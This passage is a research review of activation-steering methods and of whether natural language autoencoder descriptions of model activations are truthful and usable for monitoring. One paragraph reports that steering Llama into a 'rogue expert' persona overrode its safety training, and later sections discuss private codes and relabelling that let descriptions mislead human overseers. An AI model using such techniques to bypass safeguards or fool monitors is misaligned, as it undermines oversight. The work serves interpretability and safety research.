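Pan and colleagues steer with the reader they trained to answer questions about activations. The operator writes an instruction, such as "Please speak like a pirate", and the target model processes it. The reader then answers 15 fixed questions about the resulting activations, such as "How will the assistant express themselves?" These answers become the goal for steering, and because the reader wrote them, they are in a style it can handle.

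The target model then processes ordinary requests without the instruction. For an activation h, a question q and a desired answer a, the loss is

L(h) = −log p(a | h, q)

where p is the probability that the reader gives that answer. The gradient of L with respect to h indicates how to change the activation to make the answer more likely. In principle, the researchers could apply that change directly. Instead, they pass the gradient further back and use it to train a small set of added weights in the target model, which makes the steered model much cheaper to run. The output is therefore a fine-tuned model, and every new instruction needs its own training run.

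The main numerical test used pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they express a stereotype, for example by saying that people in trailer parks, or in mansions, are alcoholics. An unbiased model should find both versions equally likely. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Method | Average gap in log-likelihood | Pairs where the stereotype is more likely |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.05 | 64.3% |
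| Prompt ("Pretend you are unbiased.") | 3.95 | 67.9% |
| Representation engineering (RepE), fine-tuned version | 4.38 | 61.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.61 | 64.5% |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | 3.82 | 61.7% |
| LatentQA | 3.70 | 60.9% |

LatentQA was the only method with a statistically significant improvement on both measures, though its lead over DPO is small compared with the margins of error. On Gemma-3-4B, it also had the smallest gap in log-likelihood. But it lowered the share of pairs in which the model favoured the stereotype from 57.3% to 47.6%, overshooting the ideal of 50%. Prompting (50.8%) and DPO (51.2%) both came closer to that ideal.

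Another test measured how well each method could make a model continue a text with the opposite sentiment. The continuations were scored from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). LatentQA did best at making text negative, scoring 2.41 against 2.52 for RepE. When the goal was positive text, it scored 2.83, well below RepE's 3.19 and about the same as a prompt (2.80).

Steering Llama to act as a rogue expert made it give harmful answers to all 30 harmful requests in a test set. The unsteered model answered none of them, but it received only the requests, without a persona prompt. The test shows that the method can overcome safety training, but not whether it does so better than a prompt with the same persona.

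The loss depends on the reader's answer, not on the target model's behaviour, so training could find a change that makes the reader give the rewarded answer but has little other effect. The forum post *Dreaming Vectors* proposes searching for such cases deliberately, by using gradients through an Activation Oracle to find vectors that produce the desired answer from the oracle but do not steer the target model. Steering with an edited description involves no such search.

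### A network that writes the vector

*HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to convert an instruction directly into a steering vector. The simplest version of this network is built much like the AR. A copy of the target model without its later layers processes the instruction, and a small network converts the activation at the last token into a vector. The AR is trained to reproduce an activation, but HyperSteer's network is trained to output a vector that, when added at every token, makes the target model write a particular answer.

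The training data come from AxBench, a steering benchmark with about 16,000 instructions, such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax". In the evaluation, GPT-4o-mini gives each response three separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for following the steering instruction, answering the user's request and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response that gets 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

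Sun and colleagues compared three versions of the network, which differ in how much they can read. These are their scores on instructions that were not in the training data:

| What the network reads | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction only | 0.373 | 0.633 |
| The instruction and the user's request | 0.480 | 0.760 |
| The instruction and the target model's activations on the request | 0.608 | 0.934 |
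| No network: the instruction goes into the prompt | 0.762 | 1.091 |

Giving HyperSteer access to the current activations as well as the instruction raised its score by 0.24 on the smaller model and 0.30 on the larger one, compared with the instruction alone. This is the closest available evidence that steering works better when it takes the current state into account. It isn't conclusive, because the version that reads activations also has extra attention modules. HyperSteer also produces no text describing the activations, so only the network can use this information, not an operator.

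HyperSteer performs about as well as prompting on instructions from its training data, where it scored 1.091 on the larger model and prompting scored 1.075, but it does worse than prompting on new instructions. The paper's abstract describes it as on par with prompting, which is true only for the training instructions. HyperSteer's score rises only with the logarithm of the number of training instructions, so further gains would need far more of them.

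In a small side experiment, the researchers trained the instruction-only version to copy existing steering vectors instead of training it on the target model's output. It did about as well on new instructions (0.375 against 0.340). So a network can learn to steer by reconstructing vectors, at least when those vectors already steer well. The AR, however, reconstructs ordinary activations, which nobody selected for how well they steer.

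### Editing an activation with a flow model

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniSteer*, replace the activation with an edited version instead of adding a vector. They use a flow model, which learns to turn random noise into activations gradually. In training, an activation a₁ is mixed with a random vector a₀:

aₜ = (1 − t) a₀ + t a₁

The model receives the mixture, the value of t, the layer, the token position and a short text such as "Be helpful". It learns to predict a₁ − a₀, the direction from the noise to the activation. After training, following the predicted directions from t = 0 to t = 1 produces an activation that fits the text. Following them backwards turns an existing activation into noise.

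An edit goes only part of the way back:

1. Start with the current activation at t = 1 and a text for its current condition.
2. Follow the flow backwards to t = 1 − λ under that text.
3. Follow it forwards to t = 1 under the text for the desired condition.
4. Put the result in place of the original activation.

The edit strength λ ranges from 0, which leaves the activation unchanged, to 1, which takes it all the way back to noise and keeps the least of the original.

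Like an edited description, this method uses one text for the state before the change and another for the state after. The flow model can test candidates for the "before" text but cannot write one from the activation. It partly undoes and rebuilds the activation under each candidate, then chooses the one with the smallest error. With Qwen2.5-7B, this test correctly told toxic from non-toxic text 85% of the time. An AV's description might serve as the "before" text, although UniSteer was trained on labels and lists of requirements rather than paragraphs about an activation.

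Each target model needs its own flow model, trained on about 270,000 examples of character traits, concepts and formatting rules. Shi and colleagues compared UniSteer with a difference-of-means method, RepE and two methods that learn more complex changes, LoReFT and ODESteer. They fitted these separately for each trait, concept or type of rule. Each cell gives UniSteer's score, then the best score among the other four:

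| Test | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing a trait such as sycophancy (0–100) | 72.0 / 67.3 | 77.7 / 54.7 | 81.8 / 80.7 |
| Truthful and informative answers (%) | 68.0 / 72.5 | 71.4 / 73.9 | 90.8 / 87.7 |
| AxBench, ten concepts (0–2) | 0.36 / 0.42 | 0.74 / 0.56 | 0.68 / 0.60 |
| Meeting all checkable rules, up to 5 per request (%) | 14.7 / 14.5 | 12.9 / 13.7 | 21.5 / 21.3 |
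| The same, up to 10 per request (%) | 6.8 / 5.8 | 6.6 / 5.2 | 13.1 / 11.5 |

UniSteer is clearly competitive with methods fitted to each task, but the comparison favors it in some ways. The trait score leaves out answers that the judge found incoherent, so steering that ruins some answers doesn't lower the score. Only the tests with formatting rules include a prompting baseline, because their prompts already contain the rules. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B scored 21.5% with up to five rules and 10.4% with up to ten, so UniSteer added nothing in one case and 2.6 points in the other.

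The researchers used a single trained model but tuned λ and other settings separately for each benchmark. λ ranged from 0.1 for formatting rules to 0.6 for AxBench. They have not tested long texts, conversations with several turns or multi-step reasoning.

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, present a related method, FLAS, whose flow starts from the current activation instead of noise. They train it on the target model's output, as Sun and colleagues do. FLAS moves the activation in three steps and recomputes the direction before each one:

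hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/3) · v(hₖ, tₖ, c)

In this formula, c is the text of the instruction, v is the learned direction, tₖ is how far the flow has run, and T sets the strength. On new AxBench instructions, FLAS scored 1.015 on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.762 for prompting. On the 9B model, its lead over prompting was only 0.022. With one step instead of three, its score on the 2B model fell to 0.837. An edit direction also moves the activation in one straight step, which may limit how well it can steer.

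### Side effects

AxBench covers only two side effects, lost fluency and failure to answer the request. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) measures eleven, including effects on mathematics, knowledge, social bias and refusals. It compares 23 methods, including HyperSteer and FLAS, on two Gemma-2 models. No activation-steering method expressed the desired concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without causing more side effects overall.

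On the 2B model, for example, FLAS raised the concept score by 1.06 points and prompting raised it by 0.96. But FLAS reduced the relevance of answers to the request by 0.67 points, compared with 0.11 for prompting. When requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, FLAS kept only 43% of its overall gain and HyperSteer kept 57%, while prompting kept all of its gain.

The amount of training may explain some of this. Yang, Jiang and colleagues trained on 500 concepts, whereas Jin and colleagues trained on 16,000 and found that FLAS overtook prompting only once the number of concepts reached somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500. A method can do well on AxBench and still cause damage that AxBench doesn't measure. Nobody has run this wider set of tests on edited descriptions.

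### How these methods compare with editing a description

| Method | What the operator sees of the current state | What limits the change | What a new instruction requires | Measured steering quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited description | A text about it, which may be false | Only the difference between two texts is added, at chosen tokens | A new edit | Two small demonstrations and one study of reasoning length |
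| LatentQA | Answers to any questions the operator asks | Few trainable weights, but they affect every later run | A new training run | Best on stereotypes in Llama, mixed on sentiment |
| HyperSteer | Nothing | No explicit limit; acts at every token | New text | Below prompting on new instructions |
| UniSteer | The best match from a list of labels | The edit strength λ | New text, and new settings for a new kind of task | Often better than methods fitted to each task |
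| FLAS | Nothing | The strength T; acts at every token | New text | Above prompting on AxBench, with more side effects |

None of these methods searches for the smallest change that achieves the goal. Editing a description comes closest, since an operator can change a few words and leave the rest alone, but a small change in wording does not guarantee a small or clean change in the activation, as Vitenko's paraphrases showed. LatentQA gives the operator the least control over when the change applies, because its change stays in the weights until someone removes them.

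The tests also favour methods that don't use the current activation. In AxBench, the model gets an ordinary request and the method has to add a concept, so the activation usually contains nothing relevant to remove. But in the couplet experiment, the edit had to replace "rabbit". A description should be most useful in cases like this, where the operator needs to know what the activation contains before deciding what to change.

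### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare an edited description with a fresh instruction on the same task. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues were not trying to outperform other steering methods, and Vitenko did not test VERS against hand-written text or a network such as HyperSteer. None of the 23 methods in the side-effects study edits descriptions.

Qwen2.5-7B would be a convenient model for the test, because it has a released NLA and Shi and colleagues have already steered it with UniSteer. Researchers could compare four ways of making the same change:

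- edit the AV's description and add the resulting edit direction
- write a new text in the AV's style, without looking at the activation, and subtract the AR's output for a neutral text
- give UniSteer the instruction
- put the instruction in the prompt

Half of the tasks should add something new, and half should replace something the model already represents. The strength of each method should be tuned separately. If the edited description works better than the other methods only on the replacement tasks, then knowing the model's current state helps on the tasks where we would expect it to.

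## Whether a good reconstruction shows that the description is true

An operator who edits a description to replace something in an activation, such as the rabbit rhyme, needs the description to be accurate. The usual evidence for accuracy is good reconstruction. If the AR can restore an activation from the text alone, the text presumably describes what the activation contains. Anthropic encouraged this inference when it announced NLAs, writing that as reconstruction improves over training, "the text explanations become more informative as well". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are more careful in the paper itself, where they acknowledge that the training objective does not reward true descriptions.

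### Four properties of a description

A description can be good in four different ways, and each needs its own test.

| Property | What has it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient for reconstruction | The whole description | Compare the AR's output with the original activation |
| True of the source text | A single claim | Compare the claim with what the model read |
| Grounded | A single claim | Alter only that claim and see whether the reconstruction gets worse |
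| True of the state's causal role | A claim about what the state does | Change the state and watch the target model's output |

The couplet experiment shows how a description can support a good reconstruction without being true. The description wrongly gave the final token of the source text as "rabbit", when the line ends in "grab it". But editing the rabbit wording produced a vector that changed the rhyme, so the AR's output depended on that wording. The wording was also a good indication of what the model was about to write.

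FVE measures only sufficiency. A high FVE may also be evidence for the other three properties, depending on how the AV and AR achieve it.

### Rewriting the text

An inaccurate description could still score well if its wording contained a hidden code, such as the order of the points or an odd choice of synonyms. Rewriting the description should destroy such a code while preserving the meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training.

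Two other rewrites lowered FVE substantially. One made the description coherent by removing claims that contradicted each other, and the other compressed it to two or three sentences. The researchers expected these losses because both rewrites remove information. That is a reasonable answer to the concern that the descriptions contain a hidden code. But the contradictory claims that the first rewrite removed could not all be true, so the AR was probably getting useful information from some false ones.

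*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) ran similar tests on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Its score is cosine similarity, rescaled so that 0 is the similarity between mismatched activations and 1 is a perfect match.

| Change to the description | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Mask function words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
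| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask content words | 0.04 |

The AR evidently relies on the general meaning of the content words rather than their exact form. But accurate content isn't enough for a high score. When Dingeto gave the AR the source text itself instead of a description, the score was only 0.27, which Dingeto attributes partly to the AR's specialization in the style of descriptions.

Rewriting tests cannot detect a code in which one claim stands for another. Suppose an AV always writes "market" when the story is set in a forest. A paraphrase might change "market" to "bazaar" and a translation might change it to "marché", but the claim stays false and the AR can still decode it. The results are also averages, so some of the small losses that the researchers treat as harmless could come from a code that carries a small part of the information.

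### Starting from false summaries

Zhang and Turner's experiment with deliberately false summaries, which *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites, shows that descriptions can be much less accurate and still reconstruct activations almost as well. Their NLA had nearly the same FVE as an ordinary one (0.68 against 0.70), but Claude judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, meaning true of the source text, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary one.

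In the ordinary run, joint training raised FVE but reduced the share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%. In the run with false summaries, the share rose from 0.08% to 0.7%, so training favours true claims slightly in some conditions.

The Carthage tests don't contradict this, since training probably removed those additions for being useless to the AR, not for being false.

The experimenters suggest two explanations for the high FVE. One is that a few true fragments are enough to produce it, such as the snippet's final word, which Claude nearly always quoted correctly. In a side experiment, an NLA that started from only the last paragraph of each summary, which describes the end of the text, still reached an FVE of 0.67.

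The other explanation is that the falsehoods follow a pattern that the AR can learn. In a false summary of an advertisement for a Latin American textile workshop, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. This false claim still narrows the subject to traditional crafts.

These explanations imply different results from editing. If the good reconstruction depends on the true fragments, changing a false claim elsewhere in the description should have little effect on the AR's output. If it depends on the false claims, changing one could move the output a long way, in a direction that the claim's wording does not suggest.

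### Altering one claim at a time

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested individual claims by deleting them. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted checkable claims from descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations and judged whether the source text supported them. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated false one. Both trends were noisy, and the researchers consider the AR only a weak check on any single claim.

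*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* interprets this result differently. The AR may be responding to how close a claim brings it to the activation, with true claims about the text bringing it closest on average. That would explain why related falsehoods help reconstruction more than unrelated ones. It also fits the finding that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, since a training signal that favoured truth itself should have lowered that rate.

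Dingeto altered claims instead of deleting them. A language model picked out 1,517 specific claims from the Qwen NLA's descriptions and changed each to a false alternative, leaving everything else as it was. If z is the description, z′ the version with one claim changed, and r the reconstruction score, the claim counts as grounded when

r(z) − r(z′) > τ

for a chosen threshold τ. At a threshold of 0.05, only 2.1% of the claims were grounded. The figure was 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10, so it does not depend much on the threshold.

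The edits had to be precise for this to work. An earlier editing model changed only the intended claim in 68% of its edits. Most of the others also rewrote the surrounding text, which made claims look about seven times as grounded as they were. The model used for the final figures made valid edits 99% of the time.

The figure of about 2% is a lower bound, because the test misses much of the information it is meant to detect. In a control where Dingeto knew that the activation encoded a certain topic, a similar test detected it only 28% of the time. Repetition may also hide grounding. The couplet description mentions the rabbit many times, so changing one mention might hardly affect the score.

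Much of the missing detail also seems absent from the activation, or at least hard to read from it. Linear probes were about a third as accurate on specific facts as on the general subject. An AV that names Berkeley instead of Cornell may therefore be filling in a detail that the activation doesn't specify.

Even so, editing the other 98% of claims might have an effect. The score depends only on the angle between the reconstruction and the original activation. If that angle is 28 degrees, as in the earlier example, the AR's output can move to another direction 28 degrees from the activation without changing the score. Changing an ungrounded claim can therefore produce a long edit direction.

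### Private codes

To test whether an AR can depend on false claims, Dingeto needed activations whose content was known exactly, and so trained small models on 120,000 stories made from a template. Each story names a character, a place and an object, then continues with an activity and an ending. Dingeto recorded the activation after the object but before the activity, so it could not contain the activity or the ending.

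An NLA trained on these activations in the standard way described one story as follows. The whole description scored 0.94.

| Claim in the description | What the story contains | Drop in score when altered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The character is Mia | Mia | 0.01 | True, not grounded |
| She is at the market | A forest | 0.10 | False, grounded |
| She carries a mirror | A compass | 0.11 | False, grounded |
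| She goes on to paint | Juggling, later in the story | 0.14 | False, grounded |
| She finds a shell | A bead, later in the story | 0.00 | False, not grounded |

The only true claim made almost no difference to the reconstruction, while three false ones affected it. The painting is the most informative case. The model had not yet reached the activity, so "paint" could not be a poor description of it, and the pair was using that part of the sentence to convey other information.

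Dingeto found such private codes in all five standard training runs, which covered these stories and a second template about a marketplace. In the coded parts of the descriptions, the share of grounded claims was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share of true claims.

Dingeto trained an independent AR without any of the original AV's descriptions and found that the codes were private to the original pair. With the original AR, 53 to 89% of claims in the coded parts were grounded, compared with only 8 to 23% with the independent AR. True claims stayed grounded with both, so the independent AR was not simply worse at its task.

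These models are tiny, and their stories use a small, fixed vocabulary, which may make a code easy to develop. However, on Pythia-160M, a small model pretrained on ordinary text, the words in an NLA's descriptions were grounded 48% of the time and true only 6%. For the released Qwen NLA, Dingeto blames information missing from the activation, not a code.

A private code could make an edit do something quite different from what the operator intends. Suppose an operator sees "mirror" in a description, knows that the story has a compass, and changes the word to "compass" before steering. If "mirror" is how this pair encodes the compass, the edit removes the compass from the AR's output and adds whatever "compass" stands for in the code. Someone comparing the two texts would see only a harmless correction. Computing the same edit direction with an independently trained AR for the same target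 model would be a useful check, because a direction that depends on a private code should change.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Even without a code, identifying a state is different from explaining it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* illustrates this with an invented description in two parts. One part identifies the state by linking it to apologetic words such as "sorry". The other characterizes the state by claiming what it does, calling it a decision to break bad news gently.

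The AR may need only the identifying part of the description. If so, deleting the characterization would not make the reconstruction worse. Replacing it with a false one, such as a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new words change the AR's output. A false characterization could therefore score as well as a true one if the output stays as close to the original activation.

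The paper contrasts the reconstruction test with an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model appeared to represent Texas internally before answering "Austin". The researchers suppressed the Texas representation and put one for California in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento". If their explanation had been wrong, the change would probably not have produced this answer. The reconstruction test does not check a prediction about the target model's behaviour.

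The deletion test of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues does not answer this objection, because it covered only claims about the source text. They say the results do not extend to claims about the model's thinking. An AR can respond to characterizing words too, since "rewarded" and "penalized" led to different activations in the reward experiment. But the objection is that the score depends on where such words move the vector, whether or not they describe the state's role correctly.

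### The same score with different meanings

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. It draws on emergent communication, the study of signals that artificial agents develop when they train together. In these studies, a listener might have to reconstruct what the speaker saw, as the AR does, or pick the right candidate from several, as a human overseer does when judging which account of a model is true. Doing well at reconstruction does not guarantee that the listener can pick the right candidate.

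The proof imagines a rule σ that replaces every possible text with another, never giving two texts the same replacement. For example, σ could swap "rabbit" and "mouse" wherever they occur. Apply the rule to everything the AV writes, and have the AR undo it before reading. For any activation h, the new pair gives

AR′(AV′(h)) = AR(σ⁻¹(σ(AV(h)))) = AR(AV(h))

The reconstruction is the same, so FVE is too, but a person reading the new descriptions would believe that the model was planning to write "mouse". Even a perfect FVE can't rule out that the descriptions are misleading in this way.

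This result shows what is possible, not what training usually produces. The warm start and the KL penalty both favour the ordinary meanings of words. The paper acknowledges that reconstruction and usefulness to a reader might still go together among the NLAs that people actually train, so it also tests two of them.

### Choosing the true account

The experiments used the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, on 96 real conversations, and Gemma-3-12B, on 93. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts of aspects such as the topic or what the user asked for. It then wrote up to eight altered versions of each account by changing one or two claims. A monitor had to rank the true account above the altered versions using the NLA's description, the activation or the transcript.

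Some rivals look wrong even without evidence, so the researcher also ran every monitor with evidence from an unrelated conversation. If A is the share of rivals ranked below the true account and F is the same share with unrelated evidence, the gain is

(A − F) / (1 − F)

A gain of 0 means the evidence did not help, and 1 means it led to a perfect ranking. As an easier test, the rivals were true accounts of other conversations. The results for Qwen were:

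| What the monitor used | Accounts of other conversations ranked lower | Gain against altered accounts | Gain with the true account reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the transcript | 97.0% | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language model reading the description | 85.7% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| The NLA's own AR, comparing description and account | 78.6% | 17.8% | 2.0%* |
| Gemma's AR, making the same comparison | 80.6% | 18.1% | 7.3%* |
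| Linear probe on the activation | 85.7% | 17.3% | 4.9%* |

*Not distinguishable from zero.

The descriptions are good enough to identify the conversation they came from, but not to distinguish a true account of it from a slightly false one. On Gemma, a language model reading the descriptions did somewhat better, with a gain of about 25%. The near-perfect result for the transcript is partly due to the test's design, because a judge had already used the transcript to select the rival accounts.

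The AV is probably not the only cause. The probe did about as badly without using the descriptions, which again suggests that much of the detail is missing from the activation or hard to extract.

Private codes do not seem to be the main cause either. If Qwen's AV and AR shared one, Qwen's AR should have got more from Qwen's descriptions than Gemma's AR did, but it did not. Gemma's AR did 12.2 points better than Qwen's on Gemma's descriptions, which suggests that Gemma's AV and AR share some private code. But when the true account was reworded, Gemma's AR did 18.0 points worse than Qwen's, and the researcher could not explain the reversal.

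Another experiment tested the causal role of hints. The models answered multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, and each prompt contained a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D. Running the same question without the hint showed whether the hint had changed the model's answer. A linear probe on the activation just before the answer could partly distinguish cases where the hint changed the answer from cases where it did not. On one set of questions, the probe ranked a case where the hint changed the answer above one where it did not 73% of the time for Qwen and 87% for Gemma.

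Yet none of the descriptions at that token, 465 for Qwen and 630 for Gemma, mentioned a hint. No monitor that used them gained more than 8%. Descriptions at other tokens might mention the hint, but the experiment did not cover them. At this token, at least, an operator could not have found the hint's influence in the text to edit it.

### What steering adds

The best reply to these objections is that NLA descriptions can be tested without relying on reconstruction scores. Researchers can edit a description, predict how the target model's behaviour should change, and check the prediction by steering the model, as in the couplet and reward experiments.

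Steering can also detect relabelling that leaves every reconstruction unchanged. Suppose the AV and AR had swapped the meanings of "rabbit" and "mouse". The original description would mention a mouse, and changing it to "rabbit" would make the model write about a mouse. In the real experiment, putting "mouse" in the description led the model to write "mouse", so that word had roughly its ordinary meaning for the AR.

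*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts the steering results but argues that they don't validate the reconstruction score. Editing a word makes the AR produce an activation in a different region of activation space, and the model's behaviour then shows what a state in that region does. The evidence comes from this intervention, which is the same kind of test as replacing Texas with California.

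The paper proposes making this test routine. A researcher would edit one characterizing clause and compare the AR's outputs for the original and edited descriptions. If the outputs hardly differ, the clause should count as unverified. Otherwise, the researcher would steer the model with the difference and check whether it behaves as expected from the clause. An automated system could do this for a sample of clauses in every audit.

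This check tests the edited words more directly than the original ones. The calculation of the edit direction doesn't use the target model's activation, so a "mouse" direction might work whether or not the model had been planning to write "rabbit". A successful edit therefore shows that the AR can turn the new words into an effective vector, but the original description could still be wrong.

Deleting a claim from the description would be a better test of whether the claim is true. A researcher could remove every mention of the rabbit without adding a mouse, then steer with the resulting direction at the line break of the carrot couplet. The researcher could then do the same in other couplets that are equally likely to end in "rabbit" but whose descriptions don't mention one. If the carrot couplet's description is right that the model has already planned the word, the edit should reduce "rabbit"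 endings much more in that couplet than in the others. Neither the couplet experiment nor the reward experiment included this comparison.

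## How often descriptions are false, and attempts to correct them

Testing every claim in a description by steering would take too long, so an operator needs to know which claims are likely to be true. Most specific claims about the source text are false in descriptions from the NLAs that researchers have checked.

### Checking claims against the source text

Lek and colleagues measure confabulation with a judge, a language model that receives the description and the source text up to the token under study. The judge splits the description into single claims and labels each one supported if the text states or implies it, contradicted if the text is incompatible with it, and unsupported otherwise. To label a claim supported or contradicted, the judge has to quote the relevant passage. The assertion risk is the share of claims that are unsupported or contradicted.

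One of their source texts reads "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". A Qwen NLA's description gives the man's actual name as Kristopher Ellis, then his last name as Scott Gellell, then his full name as Tracy Ellzell. The text contradicts all three. But the description correctly conveys that the text reveals someone's real name, and "Ellzell" ends in the same four letters as "Grizzell". The activation came from the text's last token, which was probably a fragment of "Grizzell".

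These checks cover only claims about the input. Lek and colleagues exclude predictions about the coming text and claims about hidden computation, because these cannot be checked against the source text. Nobody knows the correct answer for a claim such as "the model suspects a test". The labels can also undervalue a useful claim, such as the couplet description's false but informative claim that the final token is "rabbit".

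Claims about the model's thinking may be false more or less often than claims about the text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites an evaluation that found a contradicted claim in nearly every NLA description, so the evaluators put little confidence in the claims they could not check. This is a sensible default. The rate for claims about thinking could be lower, because AVs are better at broad themes than at names, and a suspicion of being tested is closer to a theme. But the warm start trained the AV on another model's unverified guesses about what a model might be thinking, which could make the rate higher.

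### Error rates for Claude, and how Anthropic reads descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents, such as one about Korean historical records. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the checkable claims, sorted them by specificity and compared them with the documents.

| Type of claim | Example | Supported by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns historical records of the Joseon dynasty | about 64% |
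| Entity | The text mentions a Korean figure named Jungjong | about 28% |
| Detail | An alleged quotation | about 24% |

The judge sometimes miscategorized claims, so the small difference between entities and details may not be meaningful. The gap between themes and everything else is much larger. Most of the false claims were still related to the text. For example, one false claim in the AV's output was that the Korean text referred to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the dynasty's official annals.

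The researchers draw three rules from these results:

- Trust themes more than specific details.
- Trust a claim more if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They described the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims from the final description were more likely to be true if they also appeared in earlier ones.
- Treat the AR as only a weak check on a single claim, given the noisy results of the deletion test.

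The recurrence rule can lead a reader to accept a false claim, because the same AV writes all the descriptions and its habitual errors can recur as easily as true claims. The rule can also lead a reader to dismiss a state that lasts only one or two tokens. In the secret-word tests, descriptions revealed the word mostly at the start of the assistant's turn, so a reader who required repetition would often have missed it. The researchers tested the rule only on claims about the text, so applying it to claims about the model's thinking is an extrapolation.

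### Useful descriptions with mostly false claims

Lek and colleagues also measured how much a reader can learn from a description. In this test, the judge saw only the description and answered multiple-choice questions. Twelve tasks asked about properties of the source text, such as its topic, sentiment, tense or language. Another asked which of ten passages came next. These are the results for the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models:

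| Target model | Text properties correct | Next passage correct | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the description taken up by such claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

The two results are compatible because the questions rarely depend on the details the AV invents. A description with three wrong names still shows that a text is in English, in the present tense and about a person. Only one of the ten candidate passages is likely to match both the general subject and the last few words.

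A stricter test used pairs of similar texts with opposite answers to one question, such as who lent the book in "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". Without a description, the judge was at chance. With the right description, it typically gave the correct answer a probability of about 60 to 67% after the warm start and about 68 to 82% after joint training. Joint training also made the description of the other text in the pair much more misleading. Descriptions therefore became more specific to their own text, but they were still far from reliable on such details.

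The error rates look much higher than those for Opus 4.6, but the figures are not directly comparable. The open models are smaller, and Lek and colleagues used a different judge. They also counted claims on the source texts of the twelve classification tasks. Some of these texts, like the sentence about Jonn Hart, are very short, and an AV trained mostly on longer documents may describe a surrounding document that doesn't exist.

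### Whether training increases false claims

Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B with Anthropic's recipe. An index of confabulation rose with FVE, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. The index overstates confabulation because half of it is based on writing defects such as repetition and unfinished sentences. But false claims also increased when measured separately. Assertion risk and the share of the description taken up by false claims were up to 11 percentage points higher late in training than after the warm start.

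Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the roughly flat rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs as a sign that joint training does not directly encourage confabulation.

Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement:

- **The texts.** Short classification examples may produce more invention than ordinary documents. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the share of plausible claims also fell in the ordinary Qwen run described earlier, which used web documents.
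- **The models.** A more capable AV may find true wording that helps the AR, where a weaker one settles for a related falsehood.
- **The length limit.** Descriptions for Claude run to about 500 tokens, while those in Lek and colleagues' tests stop at 150. With less room, the AV may favour dense strings of names and quotations over general statements that are easier to get right.
- **The training algorithm.** The forum post *some observations about nla explanations* (May 2026) points out that the open-model NLAs used GRPO and the Claude NLAs an undisclosed alternative, which may work better.

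The evidence suggests that the increase is real in small open models, but it is unclear whether it also occurs in larger ones. Using the same judge to score saved checkpoints of a Claude NLA and an open NLA on the same documents would show whether the disagreement comes from the models or the measurements.

### True information that the reward ignores

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the squared-error reward, which depends only on μ(z), the average of the activations that fit a description z. The smallest error that any AR can achieve is

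2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

In their example with four equally likely directions, the average is zero with or without the word "horizontal", so the AV gets no extra reward for including the word, even though it is true and informative.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the AR a different task. Training mixes the activation x, after a fixed rescaling, with random noise ε:

xₜ = aₜ x + bₜ ε, where aₜ² + bₜ² = 1

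The AR receives both this mixture and the description, and must estimate how much of the mixture is noise. The description now helps whenever it rules out an activation that would be plausible given the mixture alone.

Suppose the true activation points right, at (1, 0), and noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 moves it to (0.55, 0.5). Without a description, there is about a 51% chance that the true activation points right and about a 44% chance that it points up. The best estimate lies between them, at (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, which moves the best estimate to (0.91, 0) and reduces the squared error to about 0.01.

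The AV's reward adds up the errors over many noise levels:

R = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ

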